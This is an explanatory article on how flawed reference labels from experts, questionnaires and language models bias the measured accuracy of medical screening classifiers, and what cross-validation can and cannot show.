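(The paper's abstract gives the corrected figures as 92.5% and 98.5%, but those are the ones from the earlier validation.)

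The correction changed only 1.2% of the labels but raised measured sensitivity by more than 12 points. Because referable disease was rare, about 5,900 incorrect positive labels made up 13% of all positive labels, and the classifier had classified every one of those cases as negative.

Re-reading only the cases where the classifier and the graders disagree favours the classifier, however. It can show that an apparent error was correct, but it can't uncover mistakes that the classifier shares with the graders. A classifier that had copied all the graders' mistakes would keep a perfect score, because there would be no disagreements to re-read.

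Wang and colleagues did check 200 agreed positives and 1,000 agreed negatives, and found that 2.5% of the positives and 0.1% of the negatives were mislabeled. They concluded that leaving these groups uncorrected would hardly matter. Applying those rates to the full dataset lowers sensitivity from 92.1% to 90.5%, which supports their conclusion. But 0.1% of 1,000 is a single photograph, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate reaches almost 0.6%. With 632,457 agreed negatives, a rate that high would mean about 3,500 more missed cases and a sensitivity of about 85%. The labels clearly made the classifier look worse than it was, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the agreed photographs, and they checked very few of those.

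### Why a bigger panel does not help

Researchers who don't trust a single expert's diagnosis often convene a panel. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels*, simulated 1,944 such studies, each 1,000 times. Every simulated participant had four imperfect test results. The experts used these to estimate the probability that the person had the condition, and the panel labelled everyone whose probability was above a threshold as having it. The researchers then measured a new test's accuracy against those labels.

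The simulated scenarios differed in prevalence, the accuracy of the four tests, the number of experts (2, 3 or 10), the number of participants (100, 360 or 1,000) and the threshold (20%, 50% or 80%). Experts differed from one another either at random or systematically, and in some scenarios one expert was overconfident.

Adding experts or participants made no difference on average. The typical error was about 8 points for sensitivity and 6 for specificity, whether the panel had two members or ten. Better component tests reduced the bias. The new test's true sensitivity was 80%, but panels estimated it at 48.5% to 73.4% when the component tests were 70% sensitive and specific, and at 60.1% to 77.4% when they were 80% sensitive and specific. Prevalence and the threshold also had large effects. Systematic differences between experts made the worst scenarios worse, while an overconfident expert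 reduced the error in some scenarios and increased it in others.

A small version worked by hand shows why extra experts add so little. Take 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the condition, and four independent tests that are each 70% sensitive and 70% specific:

| Positive results out of four | With the condition | Without it | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 6 | 88% |
| 3 | 82 | 61 | 58% |
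| 2 | 53 | 212 | 20% |
| 1 | 15 | 329 | 4% |
| 0 | 2 | 192 | 1% |

An ideal expert will estimate a 58% chance that a person with three positive results out of four has the condition. Ten ideal experts will give the same estimate, because they all see the same results. With a threshold of 50%, the panel labels all 143 of these people positive, although 61 of them do not have the condition.

The choice of threshold decides which way the labels err. These are the results for a new test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, if its errors are independent of the panel's:

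| Panel's threshold | Positive labels that are wrong | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 34% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| 80% | 12% | 74.1% | 62.0% |

The strictest panel comes closest to the true sensitivity, but it does so by labelling 152 of the 200 people with the condition as healthy. (Kellerhuis and colleagues give the new test's specificity as 70% in their abstract and 80% in their methods. Their published estimates never exceed 69.1%, which fits 70% better.)

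The simulated experts do not influence each other, whereas members of real panels may defer to a senior colleague or persuade one another. In a separate review, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues note that studies vary considerably in how they design their panels and analyse the verdicts, and in how well they report both. Whatever the design, the simulation suggests that a study would gain more from giving its experts better information than from recruiting more of them.

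### When an expert scores like a coin toss

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as simple as a biased coin to argue that scores against uncertain labels may not distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

When several experts judge each case, the majority verdict can be used as the label. If three out of five radiologists see an enlarged heart on an X-ray, the label is "enlarged heart", with a certainty of 0.6. If a further expert with similar training would also choose the majority label with a probability of 0.6, that expert's expected accuracy over many such cases is 60%, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. As certainty falls towards 0.5, this gap disappears.

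Even an expert is unlikely to score well on a large sample if the cases are uncertain. When each case has a certainty of 0.6, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 cases. With a certainty of 0.9, the chance is about 99%. On ten cases, someone tossing a coin scores 80% or more about one time in twenty. A high score on a large sample therefore requires both a skilled judge and cases on which the experts mostly agree.

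The F1 score has an additional weakness. With certainty *c* and a share *m* of positive labels, the expert's expected F1 is

F1 = 2*mc* / (2*mc* + 1 − *c*).

At a certainty of 0.9, an expert's F1 is 0.90 if half the labels are positive, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is. An expert who agrees with colleagues nine times out of ten can therefore have a very low F1 only because the condition is rare.

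It follows that an average over clear and disputed cases can make a weak classifier look like an expert. To test this, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared AI models with three other radiologists. These are F1 scores for Gemini 3.0, a general-purpose Google model that has since been superseded:

| Finding | Radiologists' vote | X-rays | Gemini 3.0 | Radiologists |
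|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | All | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Split 3–2 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| | Unanimous | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Tubes and other devices | All | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| | Split 3–2 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| | Unanimous | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

For enlarged hearts, the model performs about as well as a radiologist overall but far worse on the unanimous cases. That comparison is unreliable because only six of the unanimous X-rays (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart. The result for devices is much more reliable, since about 158 of the unanimous X-rays showed one. The model trailed the radiologists by 22 points on the unanimous X-rays but did slightly better than them on the disputed ones.

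The team also tried the method on about 200,000 mammograms. No outside doctor had read them, so the team simulated one by drawing at random from the votes that had produced the labels. The simulated doctor was therefore bound to match the theory.

Two steps in the argument are open to question. First, five votes measure certainty only roughly. If 80% of all radiologists would call a finding present, a panel of five will still split 3–2 in its favour about a fifth of the time, so some of the "uncertain" cases are fairly clear. Second, Elangovan and colleagues say that expected accuracy on such cases is about 60% whether a person or a machine does the labelling. That is true of a typical single expert, but a classifier trained on many experts' labels may learn to predict the majority's label better than any one member of the panel. They cite simulations in which models scored an F1 of 67% and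 humans 57%.

Despite both objections, scores on disputed cases are still poor evidence that a classifier is as good as an expert. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This requires several opinions per person, which the Dytective dataset lacks. Each child in the case group has a diagnosis, but the data don't show how many other professionals would have made the same one.

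### What the remedies hide

Majority voting works well against individual slips. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. But voting does not correct mistakes that they share. In the retinopathy study, the majority of the three retina specialists missed 11.9% of the eyes that they later agreed had moderate or worse disease. Voting also discards the split, so 3–2 and 5–0 verdicts become the same label. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes this point about bone marrow samples, where expert readers differ often enough to change some diagnoses. It argues that 94% accuracy against majority labels does not mean that the classifier matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

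In adjudication, experts who disagree discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or a senior colleague decides. Krause and colleagues found that adjudicated labels made improvements in their classifier easier to detect. When they gave it sharper images, its AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated labels, but by less than 0.01 against majority labels. Adjudication takes specialists' time, and the final label doesn't record the disagreement, so a reader can't tell whether a confident colleague wore the others down. Consensus can also produce a standard that differs from ordinary practice. The retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study said that they had graded more precisely than they usually do. Elangovan and colleagues treat an adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

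Probabilistic labels preserve experts' uncertainty by having each expert give a probability that the patient has the condition, so the dataset records "58%" instead of "yes". *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019), a simulation study, found that making panels choose yes or no under uncertainty distorts measured accuracy, but left open whether using probabilities would fix this in practice.

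The 1,000-person example suggests that percentage labels can help, but not if researchers simply use them as weights. Counting a person with a 58% label as 0.58 of a case gives a measured sensitivity of 55.3%, worse than the 63.0% from a yes-or-no label at the 50% threshold. This happens because people flagged by the new test are more likely to have the condition than their labels indicate.

A better method is to plot the share of people the new test flags against the probability in their label. The test flags 40% of those with a label of 20%, 59% of those with 58%, and 74% of those with 88%. These points lie on a straight line. Extending the line to a probability of 100% gives the true sensitivity, 80%, and extending it to 0% gives the true false-alarm rate, 30%. The method works only if the probabilities are accurate and the test's errors are independent of the evidence the experts saw.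 An expert's overconfidence would bend the line, and the labels alone would not reveal it. Latent class models, a related statistical approach, need similar assumptions.

When researchers lack a proper reference standard, the most cautious remedy is to report agreement with the comparison method instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Mermel (2021) argues for this in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*. The 2020 Dytective study's sensitivity of 80.6% would become "the game flagged 80.6% of children whom a professional had diagnosed with dyslexia". That wording is correct even if some of the diagnoses are wrong, but it doesn't tell parents how likely a flagged child is to have dyslexia, which is what they most want to know.

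## What happens when the label comes from a questionnaire or another AI?

All 392 participants with dyslexia in the 2020 Dytective study had a professional diagnosis. Diagnoses take time and money to collect, so many researchers use a substitute. Some use a rule-derived label, which comes from a fixed rule such as "more than three points on a questionnaire". Others use a program to identify each patient's diseases from medical records.

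Labels from a questionnaire or another AI contain mistakes. When these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's own, they lower its measured sensitivity and specificity. But such a label often comes from the same information that the classifier receives as input. The classifier can then reproduce the label, including its mistakes, and its measured accuracy can approach 100% even if the label is a poor indicator of the condition.

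### Ten questions about autism

Two public datasets for autism screening are clear examples of labels that come from a questionnaire. One covers 1,054 toddlers whose parents answered the Q-CHAT-10, a ten-question checklist. The other covers 6,075 children, adolescents and adults and uses a similar questionnaire, the AQ-10. Each record contains the ten answers, the total score, some background facts and a label for autistic traits. Several machine-learning studies report accuracies above 95% on this data.

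Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, compared the labels with the scores:

| Dataset | Score | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | Above 3 | 728 | 0 |
| Toddlers | 3 or less | 0 | 326 |
| Older children and adults | 6 or more | 1,804 | 1,076 |
| Older children and adults | Below 6 | 0 | 3,195 |

A toddler's label is positive if the score is above 3 and negative otherwise. For the older group, Ben Ammar and Karamti call the rule "6 or more" approximate, because 1,076 people who meet it have a negative label. An exact rule probably exists here too. Classifiers that received the score got essentially every label right, so the label must follow from the score and the other inputs. A rule of "7 or more" would fit if all 1,076 exceptions scored exactly 6.

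They then merged the datasets into 7,129 records and tested sixteen models by five-fold cross-validation with three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Score, answers and background facts | 1.000 |
| Answers and background facts | 0.946 |
| Background facts only | 0.766 |

A classifier that receives the score needs only to find the cut-offs. One that receives the answers also has to add them up. Neither has to learn anything about autism, because the labels have no link to a clinical diagnosis. The middle figure is lower than expected, since even a simple model can add up ten answers. In some records the answers and the score may not match.

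A classifier that perfectly reproduces a questionnaire's labels is exactly as good at finding autism as the questionnaire. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a validation study in which the Q-CHAT-10 had a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 89%. If one toddler in 36 is autistic, the estimate they use, those figures give a precision of 19%, so a classifier with perfect measured scores would be wrong about roughly four in five of the toddlers it flagged in the general population. The labels also look implausible as diagnoses, because with those error rates, about 73% of the toddlers in the dataset would have to be autistic for 69% of the labels to be positive.

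The AUC of 0.766 from background facts avoids this circularity, but it doesn't measure how well the model detects autism either, because the target is still the questionnaire result. Part of that AUC also comes from merging the datasets. Only 30% of the older group have a positive label, so a model can do fairly well by using age to work out which dataset a person came from. Within each dataset, the AUC was 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. Without age, the AUC on the merged data was 0.536, so sex, jaundice at birth and a family history of autism were almost useless as predictors.

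Predicting a questionnaire result can still be useful, for example if a classifier needs only four of the ten questions. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite a 2025 study that looked for short versions of the Q-CHAT-10 and tested them against clinicians' diagnoses, a comparison the public datasets cannot provide.

### When the inputs overlap only partly with the label

Doctors define prediabetes by blood-sugar values, and *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, a review, found that some models received those same values as inputs. The review could not determine how much this had raised the scores, because most studies did not report results for otherwise identical models with and without those values.

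*Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a more direct test. In this syndrome, blood calcium drops sharply after parathyroid surgery. The label depended partly on the level of an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, after surgery, and the classifier's most important input was the level of the same enzyme before surgery. When the team redefined the label using calcium alone, the AUC of their random forest fell only from 0.933 to 0.912. The enzyme level before surgery is only loosely tied to the label, unlike the autism score, which determines its label completely.

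Whether overlap matters also depends on what the researchers claim. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses a disease at the root of a tooth that can show up as a dark area on an X-ray. If experts label the same X-rays that the classifier analyses, their labels are adequate for the claim that it finds dark areas as experts do, but not for the claim that it detects the disease, because both will miss disease that the X-ray does not show.

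### Depression questionnaires and recorded voices

Many researchers who try to detect depression from speech take their labels from questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms, including low mood and poor sleep, have bothered a person over the past two weeks, and people who score above a cut-off are labelled depressed. The score measures the severity of reported symptoms, whatever their cause, so grief or physical illness can raise it, and people who play down their symptoms can score low.

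*Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) excluded studies that relied only on self-report scales, on the grounds that these scales are for screening and monitoring, not diagnosis. This ruled out DAIC-WOZ and AVEC, two widely used collections of recordings. The review kept 34 studies with 37 evaluations, 36 of which concerned depression. The median AUC was 0.861 among the 16 evaluations that reported one. The review did not pool the excluded results for comparison, so it does not show how much self-report labels change the scores.

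A drawback of the rule is that 23 of the 37 evaluations used Chinese recordings, because those were the ones available with clinicians' labels. Clinicians' labels are also far from perfect, as the low agreement on major depression in the American field trials showed.

The autism classifiers could rebuild the label from the questionnaire answers. A voice classifier does not receive those answers, but the same distress can affect both the answers and the voice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have depression, and that a questionnaire is 85% sensitive and 85% specific. It labels 220 people as depressed, of whom 85 have depression and 135 do not. A flawless detector of depression would flag 85 of the 220, for a measured sensitivity of 38.6%. A classifier that detected general distress and agreed with the questionnaire about everyone would score higher, at 100%, although 61% of the people it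 flagged would not have depression.

### Labels that language models extract from reports

Hospitals store huge numbers of scans with the reports radiologists wrote about them. Researchers used to extract labels from these reports with programs that searched for keywords. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, the resulting labels for ChestX-ray14, a well-known dataset, were much less accurate than its creators first reported. Many researchers now instead use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

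The simulation by Chavoshi and colleagues at Emory University, which supplied the earlier example of a perfect classifier with a measured sensitivity of 53%, was about this practice. They varied the sensitivity and specificity of the labels from 90% to 100% and the prevalence from 10% to 90%, with 10,000 synthetic cases in each setting. For a flawless classifier and the worst labels in that range, 90% on both measures, the formulas for independent errors give:

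| Prevalence | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.0% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| 70% | 95.5% | 79.4% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50.0% |

The two halves of the table mirror each other, and a simple count reproduces one published result. At a prevalence of 90%, 9,000 of the 10,000 cases have the disease and 1,000 are healthy. Labels with 90% sensitivity and perfect specificity wrongly mark 900 of the diseased cases as healthy, so 1,900 cases are labeled healthy in total. A perfect classifier classifies only the 1,000 truly healthy cases as negative, so its measured specificity is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 52.6%. Chavoshi and colleagues report about 53%.

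The overlap between the classifier's mistakes and the language model's mattered most when the classifier had 95% sensitivity and specificity, prevalence was 10%, and the labels were 90% sensitive and 95% specific. The classifier's measured sensitivity could then be anywhere from 63% to 100%, depending on the overlap. With independent errors it would be 65%, near the bottom of that range. The 5,000 random trials in each setting assumed independence, so they nearly always understated the classifier's performance.

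Chavoshi and colleagues recommend adapting the language model's instructions to the prevalence of the finding. For a rare disease, the instructions should above all prevent false positives. In their simulation, raising label specificity from 90% to 100% reduced the uncertainty in measured sensitivity by up to 24 points, while the same improvement in label sensitivity reduced it by at most 6 points.

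### How often language models mislabel reports

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, pooled 28 studies of programs that extract information from radiology reports. The 13 studies that used language models had a combined sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. With labels of that quality and a prevalence of 10%, a flawless classifier would have a measured sensitivity of 77%. But results differed greatly between studies, and the average may not describe newer models because the literature search ended in November 2024.

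Language models do better on reports with a fixed structure. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) used 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, that doctors had written with a template. The best of 22 language models copied the findings into a table with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for eight radiologists. A hybrid method, which applied fixed rules first and used a language model only where the rules failed, got 99.8% of the entries right.

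The hybrid's score is partly circular. For about 98% of the entries, the team took the output of the fixed rules as the correct answer, and the hybrid used the same output, so it could not be marked wrong. The effect was probably small, because an audit of 400 of these entries found no mistakes in the rules' output.

Language models can also label a diagnosis when a text describes only symptoms. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person checked a language model's diagnosis labels on a sample of 300 machine-written clinical texts. The model had missed no diagnoses, but 19 of its 51 positive labels were wrong. The team then reviewed 186 positive labels in their ground truth that were based on symptoms alone, and changed 118 of them to negative. A flawless classifier scored against positive labels with the sample's error rate would have a measured sensitivity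 of 63%.

Language models can also miss uncertainty in a report. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o labelled X-ray reports on the collarbone, elbow and thumb with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy, but it recognised only some of the cases people had marked as uncertain.

Even when a report is read correctly, it may not match the image. Radiologists write reports with the patient's history in mind, while experts who label images for research usually see only the image. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label 650 chest X-rays and, separately, the matching reports. The choice of labels changed the classifiers' AUCs and their ranking, and for some findings the best classifier under one set of labels did badly under the other.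 Random label noise would preserve the order of the true AUCs, apart from chance differences in the sample. The changes in ranking therefore suggest that image labels and report labels differ systematically, and that some classifiers have learned to match one set.

### Do the labeller and the classifier make the same mistakes?

The direction of the bias depends on whether language models mislabel the same patients that the classifiers misjudge, and none of these measurements shows whether they do. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. The study used GPT-4o to label about 2,100 chest X-ray reports as "diseased" or "no disease", then trained and tested four image classifiers on those labels. The best had an AUC of 0.832.

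A radiologist had labelled 210 of the reports for comparison. GPT-4o missed 12 of the 126 diseased cases and labelled 3 of the 84 healthy ones as diseased. The team suggests that the radiologist ignored minor abnormalities, but that could explain at most the 3 cases where only GPT-4o reported disease.

If the test labels contain the same shares of mistakes, and the classifier's errors are independent of them, the true AUC would be about 0.89. But GPT-4o also wrote the training labels, so the classifier may have learned some of its systematic mistakes, and the true AUC could then be below 0.832. The classifier cannot learn mistakes that are unrelated to the image, such as those GPT-4o makes when it misreads an awkward sentence. A radiologist's labels for the test images would show whether 0.832 is too low or too high.

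When a language model produces the labels, the risk of shared errors is greater if the classifier is also a language model that reads patients' notes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that their errors were substantially correlated, more so among the more accurate models. The questions were general, not clinical, but the result is a reason not to assume that the classifier's errors are independent of errors in the labels. Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two tests. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the measured difference in sensitivity or specificity only when one test shared its errors and the other did not. A hospital that scored an older classifier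 and a new language model against labels from a similar language model would be in that situation.

### Cheap labels for training, better ones for testing

Substitute labels are useful because they make it practical to label large datasets. Fink and colleagues estimated that one radiologist would need about 32 hours to label their reports, while the hybrid method took about one hour. A classifier can still learn a lot from labels with some mistakes. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) trained classifiers on a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays and found that better automatic labels led to better classifiers. The evidence is convincing because the team scored the classifiers against labels that radiologists had made from the images.

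This defence does not extend to the test set, where mistakes in the labels distort the score itself. *How machine learning on real world clinical data improves adverse event recording*, a study of complications after endoscopic surgery, trained on labels from a language model for bleeding and perforation, but tested only on the 500 of 2,490 cases that an expert had labelled by hand. The expert also worked from written reports, so the labels would still miss any complication that nobody recorded. Checking a test set of this size by hand would take less than six hours at the pace of the radiologists in Heidelberg, who needed about 40 seconds per report.

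## What can cross-validation show, and what can it not?

Many teams that build screening classifiers have only one dataset, with no hand-checked test labels and no second group of people to test on. Cross-validation lets them hold back each part of the dataset in turn, train on the rest, and test on the part held back. The average score is useful, but researchers sometimes conclude more from it, and from the agreement between scores on different parts, than either can support.

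### What the average of ten tests estimates

In the 2020 Dytective study, Rello and colleagues trained ten random forests from scratch, each on about 3,280 people, and tested each on the remaining tenth of the participants, called a fold. The published results pool the predictions from all ten folds.

A school would not use any of these ten forests, because a team would normally train an eleventh on everybody for that purpose. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, therefore describe cross-validation as a test of a modelling strategy rather than of one fitted model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a more precise version of this point for ordinary linear regression. Suppose two researchers have identical inputs but collect their outcomes separately, and each cross-validates a model. The second researcher's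 result is as good a guide to the error of the first researcher's model as the first researcher's own result. Cross-validation gives a good estimate of the average error of models trained on many samples from the same population. With thousands of participants and a stable method, the difference between that average and the error of the final model probably matters little.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) defines the target of cross-validation as the expected score on a held-out person from the same population as the training sample. The shared population matters for label noise because the paper's notation represents a person as a set of inputs and a recorded outcome, which in a screening dataset is the label. So the Dytective study's scores are forecasts for new participants whom a team recruits and labels in the same way, not for children whom nobody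 has examined.

### Why the folds agree on a wrong number

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the classifier and the labels make independent errors, and wrong labels reduce measured sensitivity from its true value of 90% to 63.3%. If a team shuffles these people into ten folds of 1,000, each fold gets about 135 people with a positive label, and about 45 of those labels are wrong. The expected sensitivity is 63.3% in every fold. The standard deviation between folds is about four points, so most results fall between 55% and 72%. With 100,000 people, the standard deviation is 1.3 points, and the results of all ten folds are close to 63.3%, about 27 points below the true sensitivity.

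Shuffling spreads the wrong labels evenly across the ten folds, so the errors bias the score by the same amount in each. Differences between the fold scores show how much the score depends on which people landed in which fold, but they do not reveal this shared bias.

Some faults even make the spread between folds smaller. A classifier that can recompute a questionnaire's cut-off from its inputs, as in the autism datasets, scores close to 100% in every fold. In *Cough sound spectro-temporal analysis and automated detection using Vision Transformers*, five-fold cross-validation gave an F1 score of 93.03% with a spread of only 0.17 points. The score was higher than in an earlier test that kept each person's coughs on one side of the split, and the researchers attributed the improvement mainly to similar coughs from one person appearing in both the training and the validation data. They kept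 the earlier result as final but still counted the cross-validation as support for the model's stability.

Cross-validation can help to find wrong labels if researchers compare groups with different shares of them. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) tests this on 1,000 simulated cases, 200 of them mislabelled. The method draws many random subsets, each with a 40% chance of including any given case, and cross-validates a classifier within each subset. It models the error as rising linearly with the subset's share of wrong labels, so a case whose subsets have a higher average error is probably mislabelled. The difference in error is small because subsets that include a particular mislabelled case contain, on average, only about 0.15 percentage points more wrong labels than subsets that include a particular correct one, and one simulation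 drew two million subsets. The method also needs wrong labels to be harder to predict than right ones. If schools overlook the same kind of child every time, the classifier can learn the pattern, and those children will not raise the error.

### Choosing between classifiers

Teams also use cross-validation to decide which of several classifiers to keep, and random label errors do less harm there. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the rule for labels that are each wrong with the same probability η, where η is below one half:

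measured error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

This is the earlier formula for measured accuracy, rewritten in terms of error and with the same label error rate for both groups. If 20% of labels are wrong, classifiers with true errors of 10% and 20% have measured errors of 26% and 32%. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six. Diochnos presents a guarantee for picking a good classifier in which the required number of people grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². When η is 20%, that is about 2.8 times as many as with perfect labels.

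In an earlier example, accuracy ranked two classifiers in the wrong order because the labels were wrong for 10% of one group and 5% of the other. Such label errors don't change how AUC ranks classifiers. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) extends this result to training. It uses a loss for which the penalties for ranking a pair of people one way and the other way always add up to the same constant. With such a loss, the classifier with the best expected AUC against the noisy labels is also the best against the true ones.

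These results assume that wrong labels fall at random within each group. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers label errors that depend on the individual case, but its guarantee that the ranking of classifiers by AUC is preserved holds only under extra conditions. Roughly, the errors must be most common among borderline cases and become rarer further from the borderline.

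An invented example breaks those conditions. Of 10,000 children, 1,000 have dyslexia. Of these, 600 misread words and have a diagnosis, while the other 400 read slowly but correctly, and the dataset records them as healthy. Classifier A flags 80% of each group. Classifier B flags 90% of those who misread words but only 10% of the slow, accurate readers. Each wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 children without dyslexia.

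| | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80.0% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Classifier B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 58.0% | 90.0% |

Classifier B looks better on both measures, although it misses 420 children with dyslexia and classifier A misses 200. For a classifier that gives only a yes or a no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so B also has the higher AUC, 0.90 against 0.835. In ten-fold cross-validation, B would score higher than A in almost every fold.

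### The Dytective data re-examined

In *GRAPHOS re-examined*, published in September 2026, Sudha and Murali corrected their own earlier analysis of the Dytective data. GRAPHOS is a method that turns the correlations between children's scores on the 32 exercises into a network and feeds measurements of that network to a classifier. Their first submission to the journal reported an improvement over a strong conventional classifier. They had obtained that result by searching 1,320 configurations for the one with the smallest p-value against the test labels, and by choosing the comparison classifier in a way that maximised the errors GRAPHOS could correct.

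They withdrew this result and started again. They trained on 2,186 participants, chose the settings and thresholds on another 729, and used the last 729 for a single test. The AUC was 0.8881 for GRAPHOS and 0.8883 for the conventional classifier.

They also repeated the procedure on ten random splits of the data. In five of them, the two classifiers differed significantly on a standard test at their chosen thresholds. Three of these differences favoured GRAPHOS and two favoured the conventional classifier, so a study using only one split could have reported a significant advantage for either. The strongest result (p = 0.0005) favoured the conventional classifier. Across all ten splits, GRAPHOS alone was right 171 times and the conventional classifier alone 162 times.

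More seriously, the four background columns alone reached an AUC of 0.724, close to the 0.744 of the whole game. Most of their predictive power comes from the native-language column, which is "yes" for 240 of the 392 cases but only 730 of the 3,252 controls. A rule that flags everyone with a "yes" would find 61% of the cases and flag 22% of the controls without using any data from the game.

Sudha and Murali then compared false positive rates in the two language groups, with each classifier at the threshold that gave it the best F1 score:

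| Inputs | AUC | False positives, column says "no" | False positives, column says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game and four background columns | 0.838 | 2.5% | 30.1% |
| The same without the native-language column | 0.810 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| Game only | 0.744 | 9.3% | 13.5% |
| Native-language column only | 0.702 | 0% | 100% |

Adding the background columns to the game measurements raises the AUC by almost a tenth, but the classifier then wrongly flags nearly one in three unaffected children in one group and one in forty in the other. Its sensitivity also differs, at 62.5% in the first group and 35.5% in the second. The game measurements are informative on their own, with an AUC of 0.785 for the "no" group and 0.688 for the "yes" group when the two were analyzed separately.

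Recruitment may not be the only explanation for the fourfold difference in dyslexia between the two groups. Rello and colleagues ranked gender and performance in Spanish classes as the two most informative of their 196 inputs. The Spanish input recorded whether a participant had ever failed a language subject. Sudha and Murali call the column in that position "other language", and they found no significant link between it and dyslexia (p = 0.054). If somebody swapped the names of the two columns while preparing the public file, the "yes" group would be the participants who had failed a language subject, and the difference would be expected. But then 730 controls would have failed one, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that admitted only controls with clean school records. The original questionnaires could show whether the names were swapped.

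Cross-validation could not have revealed this problem. Shuffling puts about 24 cases and 73 controls with a "yes" into every fold, so the column predicts the label equally well in all ten, regardless of what the column means. Sudha and Murali found the problem by breaking the results down by group.

### The tablet retest

Rello and colleagues did test their method on new people. They adapted the game for tablets, with 19, 27 or 31 exercises depending on age, and collected data from 1,395 new participants, 148 of whom had a dyslexia diagnosis. Ten new schools took part. Here are the results beside those for the same ages in the main study:

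| Age | AUC, desktop | AUC, tablet | Sensitivity, tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 0.782 | 0.663 | 72.2% |
| 9–11 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 75.8% |
| 12–17 | 0.851 | 0.806 | 78.1% |

The AUC fell in every group, and most among the youngest children, for whom early detection matters most. The retest changed the device, the exercises and the people at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The team also probably trained new forests on the tablet data instead of testing the finished classifier. A forest that expects 196 inputs cannot score a game that supplies fewer, and the paper mentions having "less training data".

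The retest is good evidence that the first result was not a fluke of one sample and that a similar game works on another device. It is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because the team used the same procedure and inclusion criteria both times. If 5% of the controls in both samples have undiagnosed dyslexia, both sets of scores are distorted in the same way, so their agreement is no evidence against the distortion. The same applies to cases whose symptoms have changed after therapy.

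In practice, though, recruitment differed between the groups. Participants with dyslexia were on average about half a year older than the others in the main study, and more than a year younger in the tablet study. Analysing each age group separately removes part of this difference. Giving a reading assessment to a random sample of the new controls would have been a stronger check.

### Keeping each person on one side of the split

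Cross-validation assumes that the people in the test fold are new to the classifier. This assumption easily fails when a dataset holds many recordings of each person, because randomly shuffling the recordings puts the same people into both the training and the test data, a problem researchers call leakage.

Rashidi, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot Study Employing a Machine Learning Approach as a Potential Method*, recorded eight people with Parkinson's disease and eight without it. The participants repeatedly held the vowel "a" over six months, and the team cut the 189 recordings into 777 pieces of 2.5 seconds. Their best classifier, a neural network, had an accuracy of 95.5% and an AUC of 0.988.

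According to their description, they split the recordings at random five times, each time using 70% for training and 30% for testing. Fifteen of the 16 participants had made twelve recordings each. The chance that all twelve of a person's recordings land in the test set is less than one in a million, so practically every voice in the test set was also in the training set.

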